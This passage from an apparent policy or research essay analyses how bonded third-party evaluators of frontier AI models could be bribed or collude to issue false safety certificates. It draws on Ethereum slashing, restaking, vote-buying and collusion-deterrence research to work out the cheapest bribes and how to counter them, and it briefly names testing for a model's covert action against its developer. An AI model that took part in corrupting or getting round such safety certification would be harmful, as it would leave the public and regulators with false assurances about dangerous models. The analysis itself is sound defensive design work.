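As Kannan and Deb explain, the collapse of a currency hurts honest and dishonest validators equally, but only the dishonest ones collect the bribe. Because a validator can't avoid this loss by refusing the bribe, the loss gives it no reason to refuse. Collective forfeiture would have the same defect if it also took the bonds of evaluators that had refused to certify the model. An evaluator that expected its colleagues to sell their verdicts would then expect to lose its bond whatever it did, and might sell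 its own verdict for very little. The version considered here takes only the bonds of evaluators that certified the model, so an evaluator can always keep its bond by refusing to certify.

### $160 million at stake, $25 million to corrupt

On the panel where A tests for cyber risks, B for biological risks and C for covert action against the developer, all three must approve the model. Their bonds are again $10 million, $50 million and $100 million, with an even chance of forfeiture after a false certificate. If the model is dangerous only in B's area, A and C approve it honestly and the developer needs to bribe only B.

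If only the evaluator at fault loses its bond, B expects to lose $25 million and will sell its approval for anything above that. Under collective forfeiture, all $160 million is at risk, but B's price is still $25 million because B cannot lose more than its own deposit. A and C now face an expected loss of $55 million between them, which B doesn't bear and the developer doesn't have to pay for.

Corrupting the certification can therefore cost far less than the total stake. If the flaw were in A's area instead, the developer could buy the certificate for $5 million, even though the total stake would still be $160 million.

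The blockchain calculation works because every validator whose stake counts towards the cost has to cheat. On this panel, A and C do their jobs properly and the false certificate is still issued. A regulator should therefore count only the bonds of evaluators that would have to cheat. If all three tested for biological risk and all had to approve, the developer would have to bribe all three, for a total of $80 million, with or without collective forfeiture.

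A and C could try to recover their losses through a contract in which B promises to repay them. If B could pay, its expected loss would rise to $80 million. But B would need another $110 million to keep that promise, and Shavell's work on people who cannot pay their debts suggests that B would ignore any part of the debt that exceeded its assets.

### When A and C would check B's work

Collective forfeiture can still help if it makes A and C look at what B is doing. Let q be the chance, in a colleague's opinion, that B's approval is false. Let d be the chance that a check would reveal this, and k the cost of the check. A colleague with a bond of S that finds the problem can refuse approval and save its deposit, so checking is worthwhile when

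q × d × p × S > k

where p is again the chance that a false certificate leads to forfeiture. Suppose that repeating B's main tests costs $1 million and reveals a false approval 80% of the time. C would pay for this if it thought there was more than a 2.5% chance that B's approval was false. A has a tenth as much to lose and would need to think the chance was above 25%. A cheaper check, such as reading B's records for $100,000, might catch half of the false approvals. C would then check at anything above 0.4% and A at anything above 4%.

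The evaluator with the largest deposit thus ends up supervising B, though it may know nothing about biology. It would also need access to B's confidential evidence, which the developer may control. If A and C both had reason to check, each would prefer that the other pay for the check, as in Varian's model of free-riding.

Whether these checks make bribery more expensive depends on what happens to B when C catches it. Suppose C always repeats the tests, which stops four in five false certificates. If the rules punish only false certificates, B loses nothing when C catches it, because C refuses and no certificate goes out. B's expected loss therefore falls from $25 million to $5 million. The developer's chance of success also falls to a fifth of what it was, so bribing B still pays whenever the certificate is worth more than $25 million.

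If B also forfeits its bond when a colleague proves that its approval was false, its chance of losing the bond rises to 90%, because C catches the false approval 80% of the time and investigators expose half of the remaining cases. The smallest bribe B would accept rises to $45 million. The developer would pay that for a one-in-five chance of a certificate, which makes sense only if the certificate is worth more than $225 million. A bond should therefore cover each false approval, whether or not a certificate followed.

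Even then, C would probably not check every time. If it did, developers would stop bribing B, B's approvals would become more reliable, and C would start skipping checks to save money. Bribery would then be profitable again. In the example, C would tend to end up checking some of the time, and about 2.5% of B's approvals would be false, the level at which checking and not checking are equally good for C. Honest mistakes count towards the 2.5%, so if B often missed flaws by accident, C would have reason to check even if nobody offered bribes.

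A and C could also charge for the risk. If they estimate a 2% chance that B gives a false approval, A's expected loss is $100,000 per certificate and C's is $1 million, and they would want at least that much in extra fees. Or they could refuse to work with B. Careful evaluators would have good reason to insist on careful colleagues, which would make it harder for a developer to assemble the three evaluators who are cheapest to bribe. But careless evaluators could still form their own panel, and a developer with an unsafe model would want to hire them.

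### How Ethereum punishes groups of offenders

Ethereum uses a correlated penalty instead of collective forfeiture, so validators that followed the rules lose nothing.

Ethereum's *Electra*, the specification of an upgrade that changed these penalties, sets out two deductions. An offender immediately loses 1/4,096 of its stake, or about 0.008 ether for a validator with 32. The software also begins to remove it from the network. About 18 days later comes the correlated penalty, which is

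min(s, 3 × s × X/T)

Here s is the offender's own stake, T is the total stake of all active validators, and X is the combined stake of all validators slashed within about 18 days before or after the offence. If validators with 5% of the total stake offend, each loses 15% of its own stake, or 4.8 ether out of 32. If validators with a third of the total stake offend, each loses its whole stake.

These rules still seem to apply. The feature list for *Fulu*, a later Ethereum upgrade, includes no change to slashing, and EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) reports that the next upgrade has no launch date on the main network.

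Ethereum uses this design because a lone offender poses little threat to it and has usually made a mistake. According to eth2book's *Slashing*, a chapter of Benjamin Edgington's guide to Ethereum, every known case but one came from an operator running the same validator on two machines, perhaps to avoid downtime. Many validators breaking the rules together could be an attack. An earlier edition of the chapter explains that 3 is the right multiplier because a successful attack needs at least a third of the validators, and multiplying by 3 ensures that they lose their whole stake.

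Until recently, the immediate deduction was 1/32 of the stake, at most one ether. Electra raised the largest stake that a single validator can use from 32 ether to 2,048, so the old fraction could have cost a large operator 64 ether for one configuration error. The new fraction takes half an ether from the same stake. *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251*, written while developers were considering the larger stakes, looked for a formula that would still punish large validators but greatly reduce the amount they could lose.

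### The same penalty on a panel of three

A holds 6.25% of the $160 million. If A alone is at fault, it loses three times that percentage of its bond under Ethereum's formula, which is 18.75%, or $1.875 million. Since A has an even chance of escaping, its expected loss is about $0.94 million, compared with $5 million if it stood to lose the whole bond. Ethereum's immediate deduction would add only about $2,400 to the amount A forfeits.

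The table gives the cost, in millions of dollars, of bribing different members of the panel. These costs apply if those who take bribes know about each other and investigators expose either all of them or none.

| Evaluators bribed | Each offender loses its whole bond | Correlated penalty with a multiplier of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 5 | 0.94 |
| B alone | 25 | 23.4 |
| C alone | 50 | 50 |
| A and B | 30 | 30 |
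| A, B and C | 80 | 80 |

The correlated penalty is heavier for a joint attack than for a lone one, but never heavier than it would be if every offender lost its whole bond. Compared with that full forfeiture, it is in effect a discount for lone offenders. The largest discount here goes to A, which was already the cheapest evaluator to bribe.

A lone validator can do little harm on Ethereum, where an attacker needs a third of the stake, so the multiplier is 3. On this panel, A alone can get a dangerous model certified, so an attacker needs only A's sixteenth of the stake. By the same reasoning, the multiplier should be 16. Every offender would then lose its whole bond, even when it acts alone, and the discount would disappear.

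The discount makes more sense when evaluators overlap. Suppose six evaluators each post $20 million, two cover each of three dangers, and all six must approve the model. The developer has to corrupt both evaluators in one area, who together hold a third of the total stake, so a multiplier of 3 fits. If both take bribes, each loses its full $20 million. If only one wrongly approves the model, it loses half its bond, and the mistake does no harm because its partner's refusal blocks the certificate.

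But the partner may also miss the flaw through an honest mistake. If the tribunal finds only the bribed evaluator at fault, that evaluator again loses only half its bond, and the certificate costs the developer $5 million instead of $10 million. Counting honest mistakes as faults would restore the full penalty, but would also punish the evaluators the discount was supposed to spare.

The developer can also pay less by keeping each bribe secret from the other evaluator. If the model fails both A's and B's tests, and each evaluator thinks it is the only one taking a bribe, A will accept about $0.94 million and B about $23.4 million. Together, that is over $5 million less than the developer would pay if they knew about each other's bribes. An evaluator might guess that a developer willing to bribe it had also bribed others, but it could not be sure how many.

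Timing is also easier to handle on Ethereum than for a tribunal. Investigators might expose A this year and B three years later. Unless the tribunal held A's bond until then, it would have to treat A as a lone offender and return most of the money before learning about B.

Ethereum's rule would therefore partly protect A, B and C from ruin after an honest mistake, but it would make A much cheaper to bribe. If a tribunal can tell honest mistakes from corruption, it can spare the honest evaluator and still take a corrupt one's whole bond.

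### One bond behind many certificates

Blockchain operators have also tried to use one deposit to secure several services. In restaking, a validator pledges the stake it has already deposited on one blockchain to other services and earns fees from all of them. It can lose the stake if it breaches the rules of any service. Chitra and Pai (2024), in *How much should you pay for restaking security?*, put the capital that restaking attracted in 2024 at more than $20 billion. Evaluators would be similarly tempted to back several certificates with one bond, because separate bonds for the frequent releases in the earlier example would tie up about $30 billion.

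Durvasula and Roughgarden (2024), in *Robust Restaking Networks*, worked out when such a system is open to attack. A group of validators can attack a set of services if two conditions hold:

- The group controls enough of the stake behind each service in the set, for example a third.
- The combined profit from corrupting all those services is greater than the group's combined stake.

The second condition makes sharing dangerous because the profits from corruption add up across services while the stake stays the same. In a simple example from Chitra and Pai, a validator with a stake of 1.1 secures two services, each worth 1 to an attacker. It would lose money by corrupting either service alone but gain 0.9 by corrupting both.

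The problem remains if forfeiture is uncertain, because a second false certificate adds less risk than the first. Suppose an evaluator has one $110 million bond behind two certificates, each worth $50 million to a developer. Selling one false certificate carries a 50% chance of forfeiture, so the expected loss is $55 million, more than any developer would pay. Selling both raises the chance to 75% and the expected loss to only $82.5 million. If two developers each paid $45 million, they and the evaluator would all come out ahead. The developers would not have to know about each other, as long as the evaluator expected to make both sales.

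With many evaluators and certificates, checking every combination of false certificates soon becomes impractical. Durvasula and Roughgarden offer a test that is stricter than necessary but easy to apply. When the evaluators on each panel all test for the same dangers and must all approve, the test divides the value of each certificate among its evaluators in proportion to their bonds, then adds up each evaluator's shares. If every evaluator's total is below its bond, and forfeiture is certain, no combination of false certificates is worth buying.

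For example, C's $100 million bond might make up 62.5% of the bonds behind a certificate worth $60 million and half of the bonds behind another worth $80 million. C's shares of the two certificates' values are $37.5 million and $40 million, or $77.5 million in total. C passes because its bond exceeds that total by about 29%. If forfeiture were not certain, C would need a larger margin or have to back fewer certificates.

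Passing the test by a narrow margin leaves the system fragile, because an evaluator might lose its bond through a mistake and leave the remaining certificates with less behind them. Durvasula and Roughgarden calculated how much of a buffer would contain the damage. Let the stake of any group that could carry out an attack exceed the profit by a fraction γ, and let an accident destroy a share ψ of the total stake. The total loss, including every later attack that the accident makes profitable, is then at most

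(1 + 1/γ) × ψ

Let x be the share of stake that the later attackers give up. Before the accident, these attackers and the owners of the lost stake could have carried out the same attacks together, so x + ψ was at least (1 + γ) times the profit. The attackers went ahead only because the profit was greater than x. Therefore x + ψ is greater than (1 + γ)x, so x is less than ψ/γ. Adding the original loss gives the formula.

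With a buffer of 10%, an accident that destroys 0.1% of the stake can lead to a total loss of no more than 1.1%. That is reassuring for a network of thousands of validators, but a certification system might have only ten evaluators. If their bonds are equal, one forfeited bond destroys 10% of the stake. With a 10% buffer, the formula's limit on the total loss is then 110%, which doesn't rule out losing the entire stake. Limiting the loss to 30% would require a buffer of 50%, and limiting it to 20% would require bonds worth twice what attackers could gain.

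Without a large enough buffer, one loss can lead to another. Chitra and Pai give an example in which twelve validators with equal stakes secure six services. Removing one validator makes a service profitable to attack, and the attackers' lost stake then exposes the next service, until nothing is left after four attacks. A scandal at one evaluator could similarly make it worthwhile to bribe others that had shared panels with it, unless the regulator quickly replaced the missing bond or suspended the affected certificates.

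Chitra and Pai nevertheless consider a buffer across the whole network wasteful. In one of their examples, a service worth 1 to an attacker needs about a thousand times more stake than it would alone, because it shares a network with a service worth 1,000. They also think that attacks on many services at once usually bring diminishing returns, and that validators will move their stake for better rewards. Under those assumptions, the right payments can keep the chain of attacks short without such a large buffer.

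Returns may diminish for some certificates. Two models from the same developer might compete for the same customers, so a false certificate for the second would add less profit than one for the first. This would not apply to two developers that each wanted to release a model. Moving the stake would also be harder, since an evaluator can't take over another's biology tests at short notice, even for higher pay.

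A more cautious regulator could count only the bond money reserved for each certificate. Durvasula and Roughgarden prove a similar guarantee for groups of services that rely on validators serving only that group, although these groups still need a buffer against attackers who also serve other services. Reserving bonds would be easier to understand but would lose most of the savings from sharing them.

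### Split and pooled stake

Some blockchain services draw stake from several restaking platforms at once. *Economic Security of Multiple Shared Security Protocols* (Nag, Bodani and Kumar, 2025) compares two such arrangements. In the split version, each platform has its own validators and pool of stake, and an attacker can compromise the service through any one pool. In the pooled version, one group of validators secures everything, and an attacker needs a third of the total stake.

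Suppose the pools hold $10 million, $50 million and $100 million. An attacker needs a third of the smallest pool, about $3.3 million, if the pools are separate, and a third of the full $160 million, about $53 million, if they are combined. Dividing the stake equally between the three pools would raise the cost of attacking the split system to about $18 million, the highest any division can achieve, but the pooled system would still cost three times as much to attack. Two of the three researchers work for Catalysis, which sells the pooled design, though this part of their result follows directly from the assumptions.

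Pooling evaluators' bonds would not by itself provide the protection that a pooled blockchain has. The pooled blockchain is stronger because its validators all vote on the same blocks, so an attacker must corrupt a third of the entire group. Putting the bonds of A, B and C into one account would not make A and C test for biological weapons. Even if the bonds were forfeited together, each evaluator would still cover a different risk area, and the developer could attack by corrupting the evaluator of just one.

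Pooling would help only if A, B and C all tested for the same dangers, which would cost more and require more access.

If the evaluators remain specialists, the finding about equal pools is more useful. Spreading the same $160 million evenly would give each evaluator a bond of about $53 million and raise the cost of the cheapest false certificate from $5 million to about $27 million. Equal bonds are appropriate when developers would gain equally from hiding each kind of risk. If they stood to gain twice as much by hiding cyber risks as by hiding biological ones, the cyber evaluator would need a bond twice as large. If A were a small nonprofit and had to get part of its deposit from C or a donor, the calculation would overstate the cost of bribing it.

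### Paying the victims

Ethereum destroys the stake it slashes, which punishes the attacker but doesn't compensate the victims. Deb and colleagues propose using part of the slashed stake as insurance. Users who could lose money in an attack buy cover at an auction, and the validators receive the premiums. After an attack, a fixed share of the slashed stake goes to the policyholders and the software destroys the rest. A successful attack forfeits at least a third of all the stake, and the system sells no more cover than the insurance share of that third, so it can pay every policy in full.

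Deb and colleagues call their goal strong cryptoeconomic safety, meaning that no honest user loses money. Ordinary safety only makes an attack unprofitable, so an attacker willing to lose money could still do a great deal of harm. Users without cover would have to wait for the risk of reversal to pass before acting on a payment.

Collective forfeiture looks better as a source of compensation than as a deterrent. If A sells a false approval, taking only A's bond provides $10 million for the victims, Ethereum's correlated penalty provides less than $2 million, and collective forfeiture provides $160 million. The total stake is the relevant number for a hospital harmed by a certified model, even though it is a poor guide to how much the developer had to pay A.

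The auction would also show how much customers thought they could lose. On a blockchain this helps to estimate the profit from corruption, because the attacker usually gains what its victims lose. With a frontier model, the developer's gain and its customers' losses can differ widely. A developer might save $50 million by hiding a flaw that later costs its customers $5 billion, or gain $1 billion from an early release that hurts nobody. A regulator would therefore have to estimate separately what the certificate was worth to the developer.

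Compensation can create a new motive for bribery. Suppose 80% of forfeited bonds go to policyholders, and someone secretly buys all the policies with a claim on the $160 million in bonds, then bribes B for just over $25 million. Investigators expose the false certificate half the time, and the policies then pay $128 million, so the expected payout is $64 million. The expected profit before premiums is about $39 million, even if the certificate itself is worth nothing.

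Deb and colleagues destroy part of the slashed stake so that attackers cannot recover their losses by buying cover. On a blockchain, where the attackers forfeit their own stake, destroying a modest share leaves them with a loss. Under collective forfeiture, most of the money comes from evaluators that did nothing wrong, so the regulator would have to destroy about 69% of it to make bribing B unprofitable. Bribing A costs only $5 million, and preventing that would mean destroying about 94%. It would be better to pay only for losses that a claimant can document. A blockchain can verify a double signature automatically, but a hospital would have to prove both that the certificate was false and that the flaw had caused its loss.

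## Whether evaluators collude or report one another

The bribe totals so far are for a developer that bargains with each evaluator separately. But a developer can also make what it pays one evaluator depend on what the others do, and a false certificate can then cost it much less. A regulator can in turn reward any evaluator that exposes another.

### Three votes for three pennies

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) gives the example of three neighbours who jointly own a green space. A builder wants to buy it cheaply and cover it with houses. The sale would leave all three worse off, and it needs two votes to pass. The builder promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation for the loss if that neighbour's vote is decisive.

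Each neighbour then reasons: "If the other two vote the same way, my vote changes nothing and I may as well take the penny. If they split, my vote decides the matter and the builder compensates me." So everyone votes yes. Because no single vote is then decisive, the builder owes no compensation and gets the land for three pennies.

Evaluators could accept the same offer. Suppose that two of three must approve, and that a false certificate would cost every evaluator $20 million in expected future business, even one that had refused, because clients would stop trusting the whole profession. Bribing two of them separately would cost $40 million. Suppose the developer instead offers each evaluator $1,000 for approving, plus a little over $20 million if its approval is decisive. Each is then better off approving whatever the others do. All three approve, so no single approval is decisive, and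 the developer pays only $3,000.

A bond changes this, provided that an evaluator loses it only for its own approval. Dal Bó distinguishes a loss L that follows from the group's decision from a cost c that follows from one's own vote. When two of three votes are enough, the briber has to pay the smaller of

2(L + c) and 3c

If each evaluator's bond adds an expected loss of $5 million for approving, obtaining the certificate through bribery costs $15 million instead of $3,000. The shared loss of $20 million adds nothing to that price. A blockchain that relies on the collapse of its currency to deter attackers has the same weakness.

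In the published version, Dal Bó (2007), a key condition is that the briber can reward decisive votes differently. If the developer could see only whether the certificate was issued, it would again have to pay $40 million, even without bonds. Hiding individual verdicts from the developer would therefore help, but this is hard when evaluators work in the developer's offices and the developer checks their reports for confidential material.

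Even simple bribes get cheaper when the developer offers them to more people than it needs. In an example from *Buying voters* (2024), two of three votes are again enough, and only each member knows its own loss from a bad decision, which could be anything from zero to some maximum. If the maximum is $20 million, offering all three about $5.9 million each, or $17.8 million in total, guarantees approval. By the same reasoning, guaranteeing approval by bribing only two of them would cost $40 million, because each would know that its vote was needed. According to testimony that *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* discusses, the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa tried to persuade jurors that he had already bought the rest of the jury.

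Dal Bó's trick works under any certification rule that requires fewer approvals than there are evaluators, such as two out of three or one out of several. It fails when all evaluators must approve, because every approval is then decisive. Under that rule, the developer in the example would have to pay each evaluator $25 million, or $75 million in total.

If approval must be unanimous, a rival that wants to block a safe model can use the same trick. It could offer each evaluator $1,000 for refusing, plus compensation if no other evaluator refuses. If all three refuse, no single refusal is decisive, so the rival owes no compensation and pays only $3,000. Evaluators would resist this only if they stood to lose something from their own false refusals.

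Dal Bó also considers letting members vote in secret, before the main vote, on whether to require unanimity. If any one member can impose that requirement, the briber can no longer buy a decision that harms the members more than it benefits the briber. A regulator could likewise let each evaluator anonymously demand unanimity for a particular model.

### Paying evaluators to agree

A regulator that cannot tell whether a model is safe could pay evaluators for agreeing with each other, on the assumption that honest evaluators usually agree. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes how a briber can take over such a scheme at no cost. The attack, which Buterin credits to Andrew Miller, targets systems that pay each voter a reward P for voting with the majority.

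Suppose P is $1 million. The developer promises $1.01 million to every evaluator that approves the model if the majority refuses it, and nothing if the majority approves. One evaluator's payoffs are then as follows:

| | Most others refuse | Most others approve |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses | $1 million | $0 |
| It approves, without the promise | $0 | $1 million |
| It approves, with the promise | $1.01 million | $1 million |

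The promise makes approving more profitable for each evaluator, whatever the others do. If every evaluator follows its own interest, the majority approves and the developer owes nothing. The evaluators don't have to believe the attack will work, because the developer bears the risk of failure.

Deposits force the developer to promise more, but it may not have to pay more. If anyone in the minority also lost a $20 million bond, the developer would have to promise each evaluator more than $21 million, but it would still pay nothing if the attack succeeded. Buterin thinks deposits may be enough protection where no attacker can prove that it has the money it promises, but a large AI company could easily prove this.

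Requiring every evaluator to approve makes the attack riskier for the developer. Under majority voting, a single honest evaluator on a panel of three is outvoted, and the developer pays nothing. Under unanimity, that evaluator blocks the certificate, and the developer owes money to the two that approved. A more complete solution is to check verdicts against outside evidence, as with the repeat readings in Gujarat, so that evaluators earn nothing just for agreeing with one another.

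Both attacks work only if people trust the briber to pay. No court would enforce promises to pay bribes, but a developer that hires the same evaluators year after year can build a reputation for keeping them.

Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024), in *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives*, found that slashing makes honest behaviour stable if every bribe is smaller than the validator's deposit, because no validator gains by being the only one to cheat. But it can also be stable for everyone to take the bribe. If all the others cheat, the attack will succeed and the currency will fall, so a validator who stays honest saves only a deposit that has lost much of its value. The more destructive the attack, the smaller the bribes needed to sustain it. Evaluators could avoid this problem by posting bonds in dollars, but it would return if the bonds were made up of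 shares in AI companies.

Karakostas and colleagues assume that a validator always loses its deposit once someone can prove that it cheated. Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026), in *Too Late to Slash*, drop that assumption. On a blockchain, the validators themselves have to process the penalty, and a large enough group of cheats can refuse to do so until they have withdrawn their money. Chung and Liu-Zhang show that validators can find out whether they have enough accomplices before any of them does anything punishable. They contrast such deposits with ordinary collateral, which an outsider such as a court can seize. A certification scheme would have the same flaw if a committee of evaluators decided when evaluators lost their bonds.

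### A prisoner's dilemma for evaluators

Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, propose stopping bribery by sending two corruptible supervisors when no honest one is available. If their reports agree, neither is rewarded or punished. If the reports differ, the supervisor who told the truth can prove it and receives a reward R, while the liar suffers a punishment P.

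Suppose a false certificate is worth $40 million to a developer and needs the approval of two evaluators. The developer can then afford at most $20 million for each. Set the reward and the punishment both at $21 million. An evaluator that has found the flaw faces these payoffs:

| | The other reports the flaw | The other takes the bribe |
|---|---|---|
| It reports the flaw | $0 | $21 million |
| It takes the bribe and approves | −$1 million | $20 million |

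Reporting is better in both columns, so both evaluators report, although each would be $20 million richer if both lied. The punishment has to be at least as large as the bribe so that nobody wants to lie alone, and the reward has to exceed the bribe so that nobody wants to join a liar.

A lone evaluator with an even chance of exposure would need an $80 million bond to protect the same certificate. Two evaluators need bonds of only $21 million each, because a colleague who already knows the truth replaces an uncertain investigation. A forfeited bond could pay for the reward. For a certificate worth $1.7 billion, however, each bond would still have to exceed $850 million, and so would the reward. Kofman and Lawarrée suggest non-financial punishments, up to imprisonment, for people who cannot pay.

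Two full evaluations are expensive, so Kofman and Lawarrée also asked whether the second supervisor could be used only some of the time, after the first had given a favourable report. A heavier punishment doesn't make up for the second supervisor's absences if supervisors never know who came first. When each expects the other to take the bribe, neither expects to be punished, so even an infinite penalty has no effect. Always telling the second supervisor that it is second also fails, because the developer can pay it slightly more than the reward and give the first one very little.

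The solution is to tell the second evaluator only some of the time that it is second, and to hide from the developer when this happens. A second evaluator examines half of the approved models, and in half of those cases it is told that it is second. If it has been told and finds the flaw, it knows that the first evaluator lied, and it will refuse any bribe smaller than the full reward. The developer does not know when it needs to offer that much.

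With a reward of $33 million and a punishment of $88 million, an evaluator that has not learned its position would want a bribe of about $24.2 million to approve. The developer can afford at most $24 million, because it might pay the bribe and still lose the certificate, so bribery narrowly fails. The regulator has halved the number of second evaluations, but the punishment has risen from $21 million to $88 million.

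This secrecy would be hard to keep in frontier AI because developers and evaluators announce their projects, so a second evaluator would usually know that it was second. In the model, the reward would then have to exceed the full $40 million. That would invite another fraud, in which the developer could arrange for a friendly evaluator to expose it, give up the $40 million certificate and share the larger reward.

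Kofman and Lawarrée also assume that supervisors always find the truth and can prove it. If evaluators sometimes miss flaws, a disagreement between two reports does not show that anyone took a bribe. A punishment large enough to deter bribery would then also fall on honest evaluators.

### Dividing the evidence

A regulator could give each evaluator only part of the evidence instead of having them all do the same work. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that splitting tasks and information between regulators can protect against capture even when none of them is benevolent. Each regulator has less discretion to sell and doesn't know exactly what the others have found, which makes a corrupt deal harder to strike.

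For example, one evaluator might read a model's training records while another tests the finished model, and either might find the same flaw. If the second has a 50% chance of finding it and would report it, the first evaluator's silence is worth at most half the value of the certificate. If each evaluator instead tests for a different danger, one corrupt evaluator is enough to hide a flaw.

Laffont and Martimort obtain this result when the regulators make corrupt offers that the firm would accept whatever its private circumstances. The government must also adjust its rules to exploit the regulators' lack of coordination. In *Multiregulation and Development*, a plainer account of this work, Laffont (2000) says a major weakness of such arguments is that they assume the separated regulators will not collude with each other. If they collude perfectly, they act as a single regulator and the benefit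 disappears. Imperfect collusion leaves some benefit, as long as the regulators keep some information from each other.

### When the same evaluators keep meeting

Kofman and Lawarrée note that the two supervisors in their model must not communicate, and that collusion becomes more likely if the game is repeated. They think ruling out communication is reasonable when the principal can choose from a very large pool of supervisors, as a government can. But Anthropic and OpenAI have named only six outside organisations between them, and staff move among evaluators, developers and funders.

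The prospect of repeated deals can remove the incentive to report in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two evaluators can each earn $20 million per deal by staying silent, or one can collect $21 million by exposing the other, after which nobody will collude with it again. Exposure brings only $1 million more than one deal, so silence pays better if the chance of another such deal is more than about 5%. If the chance of another deal after each one is 80%, silence is worth an expected $100 million in total, and the reward for exposure would have to exceed that to make reporting pay better.

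Repeated dealings could lead evaluators into a habit of honesty rather than collusion, particularly if their funders and staff care more about safety than money. But a regulator could not rely on the rewards alone to produce that habit.

Laffont warns that supervisors who check each other can easily collude. If A reviews B's work on one model and B reviews A's on the next, each can overlook the other's mistakes without any payment. A regulator could make this harder by choosing reviewers at random and avoiding pairs that had recently reviewed each other, but with six organisations it would soon run out of new pairs.

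### False accusations and extortion

Rewarding evaluators for exposing corrupt colleagues also gives them a reason to accuse innocent ones, as Polinsky and Shavell found with rewards for law enforcers. *Bribery vs. extortion* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2008) examines the resulting trade-off between bribery, in which a supervisor takes money to misreport in someone's favour, and extortion, in which the supervisor demands money by threatening to misreport against them.

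Suppose a tribunal would wrongly uphold 20% of false accusations. With a $21 million reward, A could expect $4.2 million from falsely accusing B. B would expect to lose $4.2 million of its own $21 million bond and some of its reputation, so it might pay A slightly more than $4.2 million not to accuse it. A's threat to accuse B is believable because A would profit from carrying it out.

The regulator could take the accuser's bond whenever the tribunal rejected an accusation. A would then expect to lose $12.6 million by accusing B falsely. But an honest evaluator whose evidence had a 40% chance of convincing the tribunal would stay silent too. The rule would be fairer if the regulator took the bond only when the tribunal found the accusation dishonest, but dishonesty would be harder to prove.

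Whether a regulator should reward evaluators for reporting one another depends largely on how easily people can fake or dispute the evidence. Khalil and colleagues call evidence hard if a supervisor can hide it but not forge it, as with a drunk driver's blood sample. Extortion is a more serious problem when incentives rest mainly on soft evidence, which can be forged. A recorded payment to an evaluator would be fairly hard evidence, but a judgement that its tests were too lenient would be soft. A regulator could therefore reward proof of bribery but not accusations of poor work.

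Khalil and colleagues conclude that a principal should always prevent extortion, but may do best to allow some bribery when evidence is soft. A bribe at least penalizes someone who behaved badly, whereas extortion penalizes someone who behaved well. The case for allowing bribery applies poorly to safety certificates. A $5 million bribe is a small penalty for a developer that gains $40 million, and the people harmed by the unsafe model are not party to the bargain.

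### Hiding a flaw after signing

If all the evaluators forfeit their deposits together, each has a reason to look for its colleagues' mistakes before it signs, but a reason to hide them after it has signed.

In the example panel, A, B and C have posted bonds of $10 million, $50 million and $100 million, and investigators have an even chance of exposing a false certificate. A year after approval, C discovers that B missed a dangerous flaw. If C reports it, all three lose their bonds, including C's $100 million. If C says nothing, its expected loss is $50 million. Silence therefore saves C $50 million in expectation, though C did nothing wrong. It also saves A $5 million and B $25 million, and the developer would willingly help them keep the secret.

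C might also decide not to look for late flaws. An embedded evaluator that stays at the company after certification is well placed to notice one, but it would have good reason to end the follow-up tests because finding a flaw could make it forfeit its bond.

A penalty for concealment would not help much, because C's whole bond is already at risk. If each evaluator lost its bond only for its own fault, C could report B's mistake without losing anything, though B would still have a reason to hide it.

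Another safeguard is to have a different body investigate after an accident. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) compares using one body to monitor a dangerous firm before and after an accident with using a separate body for each stage. A single monitor can spread bribes over a long relationship with the firm. With separate monitors, the firm and the first monitor know that the second may uncover both the misconduct and the payment, which makes corruption harder. The paper cites Canada, where the transport department both set aviation safety rules and investigated crashes until the government created an independent safety board. Likewise, no evaluator that signed a certificate should lead the investigation into whether it was false.

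But separate investigators may arrive only after an accident. C already knows about the flaw, so the regulator needs to give C a reason to report it.

### Leniency for the first to report

The regulator could let the first signatory that reports a flaw keep its bond. C would then lose nothing by reporting, whereas its expected loss from staying silent would be $50 million. It would also have to hurry, since A might find the flaw and report it first.

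Competition authorities use leniency of this kind against cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has automatically spared from prosecution the first company that confesses before an investigation begins. Applications rose from about one a year under the earlier discretionary policy to more than one a month. The economist Nathan Miller estimated in 2009 that leniency had reduced the formation of US cartels by 59% and raised the rate of detection by 62%. Those estimates depend on a statistical model, because nobody can count the cartels that stay hidden. But the rise in confessions is encouraging, because cartel members deal with each other repeatedly, as evaluators in a small profession would.

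Leniency should work best when a developer has bribed several evaluators. Suppose two of them have each posted a $20 million bond. Without leniency, confessing costs an evaluator $20 million and staying silent costs an expected $10 million, so both stay silent. If the first to confess keeps its bond, confessing first costs nothing, and an evaluator that waits may lose its full $20 million if the other confesses first.

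If the developer has bribed only one evaluator, that evaluator has no accomplice on the panel who might confess first, and badly designed leniency can make bribery cheaper. Evaluator A would normally sell its approval for anything above $5 million, half its bond. If it could see investigators coming half the time and confess before they reached it, its risk of forfeiture would fall from 50% to 25%, and its price to $2.5 million. Leniency for corrupt evaluators should therefore end when an investigation begins, and an evaluator that confesses should have to hand over the bribe. An honest evaluator that reports a newly discovered mistake deserves more generous treatment, but a tribunal would have to establish when it first knew of the mistake.

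Cartels also tend to leave better evidence than a corrupt evaluation would. Price-fixers have to tell each other what to charge, often in writing, while a developer may only have to hint to an evaluator about next year's contract.

Individual employees may be more promising informants than their organisations because they do not own the bond and there are more of them. If six people on a team know about a bribe and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, there is a 47% chance that at least one will. A reward or a guarantee of immunity could raise that figure. The law would also have to override confidentiality agreements, which would otherwise cover most of what they could reveal.

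## What could prove that a certificate was false

An employee who reports a bribe still has to convince whoever decides whether the evaluator loses its bond. Blockchains mostly avoid this problem because software can check the evidence. Chung and Liu-Zhang divide slashing into three procedures, which produce the evidence, verify it and take the money. Everyone who runs the verification gets the same result. The evidence is usually two conflicting blocks that carry the same validator's signature, and anyone who holds both can submit them.

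*Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) defines accountable safety, the standard that such rules are meant to meet. If the ledger splits into conflicting versions, a cryptographic proof must identify at least a certain number of offenders and must almost never identify an honest validator.

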